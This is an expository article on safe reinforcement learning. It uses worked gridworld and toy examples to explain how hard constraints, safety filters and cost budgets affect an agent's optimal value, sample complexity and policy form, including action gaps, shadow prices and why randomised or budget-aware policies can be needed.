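# How hard safety constraints affect reinforcement learning: lost value, slower convergence, and when neither occurs

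## What a safety constraint is and what it can cost a learner

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Safe reinforcement learning limits what the agent may do while collecting reward. For example, a robot arm must not exceed a certain torque, a car must keep its distance from other cars, and a treatment plan must stay below a maximum dose. Such limits can reduce the agent's reward or slow its learning, but sometimes they do neither. The effect depends largely on what the limit requires, because "safe" has several non-equivalent meanings in this literature.

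### A robot on nine squares

A small example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A robot moves up, down, left or right on this grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | clear |
| clear | ice | clear |
| start | pit | goal |

Reaching the goal earns 10 points and ends the run. Falling into the pit also ends the run but earns nothing. The robot always moves in the direction it chooses, except on the ice square, where any attempt to leave has a one in ten chance of sliding it into the pit.

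The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five things: a set of states (here the squares), a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less, so with γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives one move later is worth nine tenths as much.

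A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from that state:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy from then on. For the best policy, which carries a star, the Bellman equation ties the two together. The value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

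V\*(s) = max over a of Q\*(s, a), where Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) and the sum is over all next states s′.

We can calculate the value of each square by working backwards from the goal. The square above the goal has value 10, since one move down earns the 10 points. From the ice, a move right reaches that square nine times in ten, so the ice is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The square before the ice is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, and the start is worth 6.56. The other sensible route, along the top row, avoids the ice but takes six moves instead of four, so it is worth 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90 from the start. An agent that maximises reward alone therefore crosses the ice and ends up in the pit in one run in ten.

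### From limits on the average to certain avoidance

The most common way to rule that out is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha and colleagues credit to Eitan Altman's 1999 book. It adds a second signal, a safety cost c(s, a), and a budget d. The agent still maximises expected reward, but only over policies whose expected total cost stays within d. On the grid, c is 1 for a fall into the pit and 0 otherwise. At least one policy has to meet the budget, and how far below the budget the safest policy stays (the feasibility margin, ζ) considerably affects how much data learning takes.

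Researchers also write constraints in other forms. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven. Four conditions cover most of the ground:

| Constraint | Condition | When the icy route passes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d | d of at least 0.081 |
| Probability of ever being unsafe | P(sₜ unsafe for some t) ≤ δ | δ of at least 0.1 |
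| Expected cost at every step | E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξ for every t | ξ of at least 0.1 |
| Certain avoidance | P(sₜ safe for every t) = 1 | never |

The top row shows 0.081 because the fall comes on the third move, and discounting multiplies its cost by 0.9², as it would a reward. A discounted cost therefore understates the chance of failure, especially when the failure comes late.

The table lists the constraints from loosest to strictest as people usually apply them, but only the bottom position is fixed, and the order of the rest depends on the limits chosen. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one unsafe visit can never exceed the expected number of unsafe visits. A limit of 0.05 on the expected number therefore also keeps the probability at or below 0.05. It is stricter than a limit of 0.05 on the probability alone, which would allow any number of unsafe visits in the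 runs that have them. Expected-cost constraints are considered loose because their limits are usually large. If an agent is allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per run, every run can contain a violation.

A limit at every step prevents the agent from concentrating its total allowed cost in one step. Kushwaha and colleagues use the phrase more strictly than the table does, allowing no exceptions at any step, and rank this as the strictest kind of constraint. When the cost only marks failure, this constraint is equivalent to avoiding failure with certainty. A total budget can also apply to every run rather than only to the average run. Wachi and colleagues show that this reduces to a limit at every step, with the remaining budget as the threshold for the next cost.

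A "hard constraint" is a requirement that must hold at every step or with certainty. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) treats avoiding failure with certainty as the limiting case of a CMDP in which the budget is exactly zero. It starts from the largest set of states within which an agent can remain safe forever, and defines a state's safe actions as those whose every possible outcome stays inside that set. The ice is not itself a failure, but it falls outside the set because every move away from it carries some risk. The robot therefore may not step onto the ice, even though that step cannot hurt it. Four squares on the grid lose an action in this way. Where only one action is left, it is the prescribed action.

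### Safe on average

A bound on the average cost does not determine how that cost is distributed across runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a simple example in which 90 out of 100 runs cost nothing and the other 10 cost 100 each. The average is 10, well within a budget of 25, yet one run in ten costs four times the budget.

They then looked for the same pattern in trained agents. They evaluated agents from five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, over 100 runs each, with a cost budget of 25 for a run of up to 1,000 steps. In the worst tenth of runs, the cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of this is weaker evidence than it looks that agents can meet an average limit and still have very bad runs, because in eight of the nine pairings of algorithm and task the agents broke the average limit too. The exception was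 Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which solves a small constrained problem at each update. On one task its average cost was 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. It also did the task poorly, with a return (total reward per run) of 2.9, against about 25 for three of its rivals, all of which exceeded the budget.

### Prices and filters

One way to enforce a constraint is to penalise cost, so that the agent maximises r − λc, where the multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. The other is to use a safety filter, which removes or changes unsafe actions before the agent executes them. A filter can mask unsafe actions, so that the agent cannot choose them. It can replace an unsafe choice with an action already known to be safe. It can also project an unsafe choice onto the nearest safe action, which makes most sense for continuous quantities such as steering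 angles.

With only nine squares, an engineer can calculate the right penalty for a fall. A fall has probability 0.1 and comes on the third move, so a penalty of λ lowers the value of the icy route by 0.081λ, and the detour becomes better once λ exceeds 8.1. The engineer cannot calculate this threshold without knowing how slippery the ice is. Ray, Achiam and Amodei raised this objection to fixed penalties in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They argued that too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, too large a penalty may stop the agent from learning anything, and no formula converts a safety requirement into the correct penalty before training starts. Many algorithms therefore adjust λ during training.

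### Safe in the end, or safe throughout

Suppose the robot begins with no knowledge of the pit. It may fall in forty times before it learns a policy that never goes near the ice. The training was unsafe even though it produced a safe policy. These falls do no damage in a simulator, but a real robot would need repair after each one.

Wachi and colleagues list which algorithms are guaranteed to be safe during training, after convergence, or both. They mark CPO and the best-known Lagrangian methods as having neither guarantee. Ray and colleagues measured safety during training separately from the final agent's return and cost. They used the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps.

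Safety during training does not guarantee a safe final policy. An offline learner studies a fixed set of recorded data and does not act until training is over, so its training harms nobody, but the resulting policy may still be dangerous. Wachi and colleagues list two offline algorithms, CPQ and COptiDICE, as safe only during training. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes both among the baselines for PLS, a method that learns a policy offline and then searches carefully for the level of return the policy should aim for. With a cost limit of 20, every baseline broke the limit in at least one task, while PLS kept to it in all of them, including during the search.

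An agent that learns by acting needs protection while it learns. The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) switches to a policy already known to be safe whenever a pessimistic estimate of the run's total cost reaches the budget. But this kind of protection can keep the agent where it already knows it is safe, so it may never find the best route.

### What the learner loses, and compared with what

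A constraint can lower the value of the final policy, as on the grid, where the detour is worth 5.90 and the icy route 6.56. It can also raise the sample complexity, the number of observed transitions an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. In experiments, this appears as extra training steps. Finally, a constraint can increase regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with a stated benchmark policy.

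A learner can suffer one of these losses without the others. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls. After 100,000 steps, CPO had a much lower return than the other methods they tried, but it caught up when they trained it to convergence. CPO lost only time, though a reader who saw only the first measurement would have concluded that the constraint had ruined the policy. By contrast, a robot whose filter keeps it off the ice from the first move may well learn faster because it has fewer routes to try, but it permanently loses 0.66 of value. An agent may also need little data yet have high regret, if it learns a lot in few steps by trying bad routes and loses reward on them.

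That 0.66 is a loss only in comparison with the unconstrained optimum, the best policy of an agent free to do anything. The alternative benchmark is the best safe policy, the one with the highest value among those that satisfy the constraint. Writing its value as V\*_safe, the shortfall of any policy π splits in two:

V\* − V^π = (V\* − V\*_safe) + (V\*_safe − V^π).

The problem determines the left-hand bracket, so no algorithm can shrink it without breaking the constraint. The right-hand bracket is the loss caused by the learning method. For example, a robot that takes the detour on each of 1,000 runs has a regret of 656 against the unconstrained optimum and zero against the best safe policy.

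Many disagreements about whether safety reduces performance come down to whether a policy is compared with the best unconstrained policy or the best safe one. Wachi and colleagues write that constraints which must hold with certainty usually lower the reward, while Oh and colleagues write that a sufficiently permissive filter does not degrade long-run performance. Both are right, because the first claim uses the unconstrained comparison and the second uses the safe one. The theorem by Oh and colleagues concerns a perfect filter, which leaves every safe action alone and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. If a policy is within ε of the optimum in the filtered problem, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy. The best safe policy can still earn less reward than the best unconstrained one.

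The disagreement is partly about substance, though. Oh and colleagues cite earlier control studies in which a policy that did not account for its filter kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept overriding them, which made the system oscillate. A safe policy could have earned the reward lost this way.

Published scores often compare a constrained agent with an unconstrained one without separating the reward lost to the constraint itself from the reward lost to poor learning. Ray and colleagues divided each agent's return by that of an unconstrained agent and averaged the results over 18 environments. PPO-Lagrangian, which penalizes constraint violations, scored 0.24, with 2.6% of the unconstrained agent's constraint violation. The score includes no estimate of the best safe policy, so the missing 0.76 could come from hazards that block high-reward routes, from an algorithm that learned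 badly, or from any mix of the two.

More recent results make the second explanation hard to dismiss. On a successor to the same benchmark, Oh and colleagues found that filtered agents matched an unfiltered one on the goal task. On a second task, circling at speed inside a walled square, the agent with the filter that checks more strictly earned clearly more reward than the unfiltered one. The best filtered policy cannot outperform the best unfiltered policy, because every safe policy is also available to an unfiltered agent. An unfiltered agent that finishes behind a filtered one has therefore not found its best policy.

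## How a prescribed safe action lowers the value of a state

### Fewer actions, never a higher maximum

The best unfiltered policy is at least as good as the best filtered one in every state, not only from the start, and the proof is short. Write D(s) for the set of actions that a constraint leaves available in state s. The best value under the constraint, V\*_D, obeys the same Bellman equation as V\*, except that the maximum runs over D(s) alone:

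V\*_D(s) = max over a in D(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*_D(s′) ].

Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, prove that this equation has exactly one solution as long as every state keeps at least one action, and that some deterministic policy attains it. They study recommendation systems that prune a catalogue before choosing an item, but the mathematics is the same whatever the reason for removing an action. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar equation for safety, but assumes the worst possible disturbance at every step.

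If we insert V\* on the right-hand side and take the maximum over D(s), the result is at most V\*(s) in every state, because removing numbers from a list never raises its maximum. If we then insert this result on the right-hand side, the values cannot rise, because the future values are no larger than they were the first time. Repeating this step converges to V\*_D, so V\*_D(s) ≤ V\*(s) in every state.

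By the same argument, if one filter forbids everything another forbids and more, its optimal value is no higher in any state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, designed a filter that forbids an action only if it could endanger safety. They compute it from a simplified model of the environment, which has to be conservative, so the filter may still remove some safe actions. Removing them can lower the optimal value but never raise it, which is why the theorem by Oh and colleagues requires a filter that removes only what it must.

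A constraint can also remove an action from a state without lowering the state's value. On the nine-square grid, four squares lose an action, but only two lose value. From the square above the goal, the best move is down, so banning the move left onto the ice doesn't change that square's value. The ban lowers the value of the square to the left of the ice from 7.29 to 6.56. The start keeps only its best action, up, and loses value only because its best route passes through that square.

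### One prescription costs one action gap

Suppose an agent must take action a on its current visit to state s and may do whatever it likes afterwards. The most it can then expect is Q\*(s, a). Without the prescription it could expect V\*(s). The loss is therefore exactly

Δ(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a),

the action gap of the prescribed action. It is never negative, and it is zero when the safe action is also a best action. On the grid, moving up from the square beside the ice has a gap of 7.29 − 6.56 = 0.73.

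*Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) defines this quantity for every action and calls it the suboptimality gap. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) uses "action gap" only for the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, a usage it credits to Farahmand (2011). The broader definition is the useful one for safety because the safe action isn't guaranteed to be second best and may be the worst of the permitted actions in the state.

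### Adding up the gaps along a run

A safety rule usually applies at many steps, and the agent cannot return to the unconstrained optimum after the first. To find the total loss, let the agent follow a safe policy π, and let sₜ and aₜ be its state and action at step t. Writing out Q\* gives the gap at that step:

Δ(sₜ, aₜ) = V\*(sₜ) − r(sₜ, aₜ) − γ E[V\*(sₜ₊₁)].

Multiply this by γᵗ, take the expectation over runs of π, and add up steps 0 to m. The value of the second state, V\*(s₁), now appears twice, with a minus sign from step 0 and a plus sign from step 1, and cancels. The same happens to each later value up to step m, which leaves

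V\*(s₀) − E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + … + γᵐ r(sₘ, aₘ) ] − γᵐ⁺¹ E[V\*(sₘ₊₁)].

If rewards are bounded, the last term shrinks to nothing as m grows, and the expected rewards add up to V^π(s₀). So

V\*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ Δ(s₀, a₀) + γ Δ(s₁, a₁) + γ² Δ(s₂, a₂) + … ].

The total loss is the expected action gap at each step of the safe policy, multiplied by γᵗ and summed over all steps. On the grid, only one step of the detour has a positive gap, the move up from the square beside the ice. This is the second move, so the loss from the start is 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66, which matches 6.56 − 5.90.

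This is a case of the performance difference lemma, which compares any two policies. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites Kakade and Langford (2002) as one of the first references for the lemma. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves it by the same cancellation.

The gaps in the sum come from V\* and Q\*, the values of an agent with no constraint, but the visits are those of the safe policy. A large gap in a state that the safe policy never reaches therefore adds nothing to the sum. Someone who already knows Q\* can measure the loss of a given safe policy by running it and recording the gaps, without solving the constrained problem.

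### Why a standing rule costs more than a single order

The action gap measures the value lost when the safe action is prescribed once. A safety rule normally stays in force, so the agent incurs this loss each time it returns to the same state.

For example, if the best action in a state gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, the state's value with γ = 0.9 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The safe action also leads back to the state but gives a reward of 0.8. If the agent must take it only on the first step, the value is 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8, a loss of 0.2. If the agent must always take it, the value is 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8, a loss of 2. The identity gives the same result, since a gap of 0.2 at every step, discounted, adds up to 0.2 × 10. With γ = 0.99, taking the safe action once would still lose 0.2, but always taking it would lose 20.

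A permanent prescription in a single state multiplies the gap Δ by at most this factor of 1/(1 − γ). An agent that obeys the rule there and acts optimally everywhere else loses Δ on each visit, and the discounted number of visits is at most 1 + γ + γ² + …. The loss at that state is also at least Δ, because the agent visits it at least once. Between these limits, the loss depends on how often the agent returns. If, after each visit, it returns on the next step with probability p and otherwise never returns, the loss is Δ / (1 − γp).

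Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, give an example with p = 1/2. An agent can eat cake for a reward of 1, with an even chance of landing permanently in a bad state, or abstain for no reward and stay where it is. They set the value of the bad state so that eating once lowers the expected return by a small amount ε. Eating at every opportunity lowers it by ε / (1 − γ/2), which is 1.82ε when γ = 0.9. They were concerned with estimation error. Q\* gives the value of eating once and then stopping, so a learner whose estimate is off by ε may settle on eating every time and lose more than ε. For the same reason, a table of Q-values can understate the loss from a safety rule. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, uses a separate term, the policy gap, for the difference in expected return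 between a policy and another that differs from it at a given state.

The distinction makes no difference on the grid, because the robot passes the square beside the ice once and the run soon ends. It matters most in tasks that never end, such as keeping a machine balanced or a room at a set temperature, where a safety margin reduces the reward only slightly each time but applies at almost every step.

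### A shortcut, a detour and the states before them

The constraint also lowers the value of earlier states where it forbids nothing. In another invented example, again with γ = 0.9, an agent at a junction can take a shortcut that earns a reward of 10 at once or a detour that reaches the same reward three steps later. The detour is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so a constraint that prescribes it lowers the junction's value by 2.71.

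Two steps before the junction, the expected value is 0.9² × 10 = 8.10 without the constraint and 0.9² × 7.29 = 5.90 with it, a loss of 2.20. The loss is smaller the farther the agent starts from the junction, but discounting reduces the value at the same rate. As long as the junction is the only way to the reward, the constraint therefore lowers the value by 27.1% from any starting distance.

Suppose another route, worth 7.0, begins at the same upstream state. An unconstrained agent would ignore it, since the route through the junction is worth 8.10. A constrained agent takes it, which reduces its loss from 2.20 to 1.10. The discounted loss at the junction is therefore only an upper limit on the loss upstream, and the actual loss depends on the alternatives. This is one reason why the same rule can lower value substantially in a narrow corridor but very little in an open room, where the agent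 has more routes to choose from.

Other safe actions matter more when a constraint has to act early. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before it reaches the edge. The constraint may then forbid actions far from the danger, where an agent often still has other safe actions available.

Si and Wei split each step's gap into a filtering loss and a selection loss, which helps to show where such losses arise. The filtering loss is the gap of the best action that remains available. The selection loss is what the agent gives up by choosing a different action from those that remain. In their example of selection loss, a single state has two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0. If both remain available and the policy always picks the one with reward 0, it loses 1/(1 − γ), all of it selection loss.

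A selection loss can occur even when the agent chooses perfectly, as it does at the upstream state in the shortcut example. The constraint removes no action there, so the filtering loss is zero and the whole 1.10 counts as selection loss. Si and Wei point out that this can happen, because both terms use the values of an agent that faces no restriction later on. An experimenter who finds a large selection loss would have to compute V\*_D as well before attributing it to the learning algorithm.

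The split also yields a bound for a filter that sometimes removes every good action. Suppose that on all but a fraction α of discounted visits, the filter keeps some action with a gap of at most ε, and that no gap anywhere exceeds Δ_max. Then the loss is at most

[ (1 − α) ε + α Δ_max + average selection loss ] / (1 − γ).

With made-up values of γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and Δ_max = 2, and no selection loss, the bound is 1.95. The 5% of visits on which the filter removes every good action account for just over half of it. A few prescriptions that lose a lot of value can therefore matter as much as many that each lose a little.

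### When the reward already counts the harm

The shortcut has been harmless so far, so there has been no reason to forbid it. If it instead crashes 5% of the time, and a crash ends the run and subtracts C from the reward, the shortcut is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05C = 9.5 − 0.05C. The detour is still worth 7.29. These numbers are also invented.

| Penalty C for a crash | Value of the shortcut | Best choice without a constraint | Loss from prescribing the detour |
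|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.50 | shortcut | 2.21 |
| 20 | 8.50 | shortcut | 1.21 |
| 44.2 | 7.29 | either | 0 |
| 100 | 4.50 | detour | 0 |

Above C = 44.2, the policy that maximises reward already takes the detour, so the constraint doesn't change it. Below that value, each extra point of penalty reduces the measured loss by 0.05. The road, the crash rate and the rule are the same in all four rows, but the loss ranges from 2.21 to zero depending on how much of the harm the reward includes.

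This makes a reported loss of reward hard to interpret when the reward leaves the harm out. Suppose a crash does damage worth 100, but the designer's reward includes no penalty for it. An experiment using that reward would show a loss of 2.21 from the constraint. An unconstrained agent maximising the same reward would take the shortcut and, with the damage counted, obtain 4.50, whereas the constrained agent would obtain 7.29, so the constraint produces a gain of 2.79. The monotonicity theorem still holds, because it compares the best policies for the same reward, and the unconstrained agent here was maximising a reward that omitted the damage.

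*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) deliberately creates this kind of mismatch in a simulated cleaning task, where the agent's reward differs from the designer's true objective. The agent also incurs a fixed penalty on a separate cost signal. The paper derives an identity, specific to this environment, showing that a hard cap on the cost guarantees a bound on performance on the true objective. Such a guarantee requires a cost signal that tracks what the reward misses, which is easy to arrange in a gridworld and much harder elsewhere.

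Two rewards that make the same behaviour optimal can still produce very different gaps between the best and second-best action. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* compares several ways of rewarding a goal-reaching task at a discount factor of 0.95. The gap was about 0.0024 with a reward only at the goal and about 0.0485, some twenty times as large, with a penalty for every step. A loss of 0.05 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

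In principle, a designer who puts the right penalty in the reward needs no constraint for harms that can be traded off against reward. But the right penalty is hard to find, which is why Ray and colleagues objected to fixed penalties. Having several requirements makes this harder, because choosing a weight for each amounts to designing a single reward that captures all of them, as Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) observe in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*.

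A hard constraint is also stricter than any fixed penalty. If the shortcut crashes with probability p, the detour becomes better once the penalty exceeds 2.71/p − 10, which is 44.2 for a crash rate of 5%, 261 for 1% and 2,700 for 0.1%. A hard constraint forbids the shortcut at all three rates, so the rarer the crash, the more reward the agent gives up per crash avoided. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) writes a constraint that must hold with certainty as the limit of an ever larger penalty, under which any policy with some chance of a violation has a value of minus infinity. It also shows that an agent can learn which actions are unsafe without using the reward. The list of forbidden actions is therefore the same for every task in that environment, though the reward lost by obeying it varies by task.

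### The price of a budget

If the constraint instead limits expected crashes to d per run, and the reward includes no crash penalty, the agent can take the shortcut on some runs and the detour on the rest. Taking the shortcut on a fraction q of runs adds 0.05q expected crashes per run and raises the value by 2.21q. The highest achievable value therefore rises at a rate of 2.21 / 0.05 = 44.2 per unit of d until d reaches 0.05, when the agent can take the shortcut on every run.

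The multiplier λ is 44.2, the same as the penalty at which the two routes tie, because λ is the penalty per unit of cost at which an unconstrained agent would be willing to stay within the budget. With a lower penalty the agent would always take the shortcut, and with a higher one it never would. At 44.2 it is indifferent between the routes, so a mixture that exactly uses up the budget is among its best policies. λ is also the marginal value of loosening the budget, since the agent would use the extra allowance to take the shortcut more often, gaining 44.2 in value per unit of cost.

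Under standard regularity conditions, the derivative of the optimal value with respect to a budget equals the optimal multiplier for that budget, which economists call a shadow price. *CLAUSE* (2025), which describes a question-answering system that works under limits on computing effort, states this general result. When the agent has budget to spare, increasing the budget does not raise the optimal value, so the multiplier is zero. Algorithms that adjust λ during training do so to find this multiplier, which can take a long time.

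With more than two routes, the value gained per unit of extra budget depends on the current budget. A third route in the invented example could be a narrow lane with a value of 8.90 and an expected cost of 0.01.

| Budget d | Best policy | Value | Value of extra budget, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | detour | 7.29 | 161 |
| 0.005 | detour and lane, half the runs each | 8.10 | 161 |
| 0.01 | lane | 8.90 | 15 |
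| 0.03 | lane and shortcut, half the runs each | 9.20 | 15 |
| 0.05 or more | shortcut | 9.50 | 0 |

As the budget grows, the value climbs steeply at first and then flattens, because the agent uses its first units of risk where they add the most reward. The curve is always concave. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at the start of each run to choose between the best policies for two budgets. Its expected cost is halfway between the two policies' costs, and its expected reward is halfway between their rewards. The best policy for the halfway budget must do at least that well, so the curve never falls below the line segment joining two of its points. A lane worth only 7.50 at the same risk would drop out of the table, because mixing the detour with the shortcut gives 7.73 for a budget of 0.01.

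Paternain and colleagues prove this for continuous states and actions and for any number of constraints. They replace the coin with discounted visit frequencies, which measure how often a policy takes each action in each state. Any mixture of two policies' visit frequencies matches those of some single policy, so that policy can replace a coin flip between the two. Their main theorem follows from concavity: if rewards are bounded and the feasibility margin is positive, replacing each constraint with a correctly weighted penalty gives exactly the optimal value of the constrained problem.

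The argument requires the limit to apply to the average cost over runs. If every run has to stay within the budget, choosing between a low-cost and a high-cost policy by coin toss doesn't help, because the high-cost runs would exceed the halfway limit. Requiring avoidance with certainty sets the budget to zero, which leaves no feasibility margin because no policy can have a negative cost, so the theorem does not apply. A finite λ still works in the example, because any value above 161 keeps the agent on the detour. In a finite problem, the optimal value comes from a linear program, so the curve of value against budget is piecewise linear and its slope at zero is finite, though it may be very large. Shwartz and Altman (1991) used linear programming in an early study of how the best policy and its cost respond to changes in a constrained problem.

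Straight pieces meet at corners, where λ can take more than one value. At a budget of exactly 0.01, every λ between 15 and 161 makes the lane the best choice, but loosening the budget slightly gains only 15 per unit. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) shows that for convex problems, a multiplier at such a point is only an upper bound on the value of more budget, and recommends taking the smallest one.

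Because the curve is concave, an estimate based on its slope at the current budget can understate the value lost by tightening the limit, but never overstates it. At a budget of 0.03 the slope is 15, which suggests that banning risk completely would lower the value by 0.03 × 15 = 0.45. The actual loss is 9.20 − 7.29 = 1.91, more than four times as much, because the slope jumps to 161 once the budget falls below 0.01.

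## How constraints change the form of the best policy

At some budgets, the best policy in the last example was a mixture of two routes. An agent without a constraint never needs such a mixture.

### Without a constraint, the state is enough

An agent that knows Q\* can choose one action with the highest value for each state and always take it. Randomising cannot improve on this, because the value of a random choice is a weighted average of the actions' values, which cannot exceed the highest of them. Remembering how the agent reached the state doesn't help either, because future rewards depend only on the current state and the actions taken from then on.

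Every finite unconstrained MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic (it never randomises) and memoryless (it depends only on the current state). *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022) notes that backward induction finds this policy by working out the best last action in each state, then the best action one step earlier, and so on. The same policy is best from every starting state. A CMDP may have no optimal policy with these properties.

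### A coin flip worth half a point

Suppose an agent makes a single decision in a single state. A risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the average cost per run must not exceed 0.5. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p, so the best policy sets p to 0.5 and has an expected reward of 0.5. Always taking the risky action breaks the limit, so the best deterministic policy is to always take the safe action, which earns 0.

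Penalizing cost doesn't single out the coin flip either. As with the shortcut and the detour, the correct multiplier, here λ = 1, gives the right optimal value but makes the agent indifferent between all policies, including those that break the limit.

Some designers would reject a randomized policy even when it is optimal. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) requires deterministic policies because they are easier to explain.

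The best policy can also depend on where runs begin. We can call the state in the example A and add a state B, where the risky action earns 2 at a cost of 1. Each run starts in one of the two states and ends after one decision. If every run starts in A, the agent should flip its coin there. If half of the runs start in B, it should always take the risky action in B and always play safe in A. This uses up the whole average allowance of 0.5 and earns 1 per run on average. The best behaviour in A therefore depends on how often runs start in B, even though A itself is unchanged and no run visits both states.

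*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) contains a two-state example of the same effect. The effect can occur even when randomising is unnecessary. In the model of *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011), deterministic policies suffice, yet no single policy is best from every starting point. According to that paper, this is because the constraint concerns resource use, which the state doesn't record, so the agent cannot choose its actions in different states independently.

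### Why a recursion on states alone fails

The Bellman recursion relies on that independence because it finds the best action in a state by treating the value of every later state as already settled. Under a cost limit, whether an action is permissible may depend on the cost the agent has already incurred and on the cost it would incur in states it might have reached instead. McMahan describes the result as a cyclic dependence between subproblems, which a single backward pass cannot resolve.

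Lee and colleagues give an example of a learner that cycles in this way. Four states lie in a row: a failure state, s¹, s² and a goal. In s¹ the agent chooses left or right, and moves as intended with probability 0.7 and the opposite way otherwise. In s² it has no choice, and reaches the goal with probability 0.3 or returns to s¹ with probability 0.7. The agent loses a point with every move. Failure ends the run early, so choosing left always gives the better return. The only reason to choose right is to keep the probability of failure within its limit of 0.85.

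| Behaviour in s¹ | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| always right | 0.59 |
| right once, then always left | 0.73 |
| left once, then always right | 0.82 |
| always left | 0.89 |

Suppose the learner's current policy is to move right. To check whether left is safe, it calculates the risk of moving left once and then following the current policy. This is 0.82, within the limit, so it switches to left. But its policy depends only on the state, so it now moves left on every visit, which raises the risk to 0.89. Moving right once and then following this new policy has a risk of 0.73, so the learner switches back to right, and the cycle repeats forever. The cake example from the previous section had the same structure, with reward in place of risk.

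Lee and colleagues' remedy is to keep a record of failed checks. Once moving left has broken the limit, it stays banned, and the learner settles on always moving right. This is the only safe policy that is both deterministic and memoryless, but an agent with a memory can do better. Moving left on the first visit and right on later ones also respects the limit, and at their discount factor of 0.95 it loses 1.85 points on average, compared with 2.99 for always moving right.

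Past costs matter even more when a budget must hold on every run. McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove this in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* using an example with one state and two steps. At the first step, the agent incurs a cost of either 0 or the entire budget, with equal probability, whatever it does. At the second, it can either earn a reward x at a cost equal to the entire budget or earn nothing at no cost. An agent that knows the first cost can accept the reward whenever that cost was 0, earning x/2 on average. An agent that doesn't know it must always refuse and earn nothing, however large x is, because accepting with any probability risks a total cost of twice the budget.

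If the same budget applied only to the average cost, the agent could ignore the first cost. It could accept with probability one half and again earn x/2, but in a quarter of its runs the total cost would be twice the budget.

### Putting the budget into the state

The standard repair is to treat the remaining budget as part of the state, which is how Wachi and colleagues reduce a budget on every run to a limit at every step. They write the remaining budget as η, which starts at the full budget d and changes after each cost c according to

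ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ) / γ_c,

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. The reduction assumes that costs are never negative. Without discounting, η is simply what is left, written b below, and the Bellman equation works again on pairs of state and budget:

V\*(s, b) = max over a with c(s, a) ≤ b of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′, b − c(s, a)) ].

If an action's cost is random, its largest possible cost must not exceed b. The agent may reach a pair where every action's cost could exceed b. Such a pair has a value of minus infinity, so an optimal agent avoids any earlier action that could lead to it.

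McMahan and Zhu prove that solving this larger problem solves the original one, and that the agent does not need to randomise. If a policy sometimes randomises but never exceeds the budget, every action it might pick must keep the agent within budget, so the agent can replace each random choice with the most valuable of those actions and lose nothing. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses a similar argument for agents that cannot fully observe the state, when the constraint must hold after every possible history.

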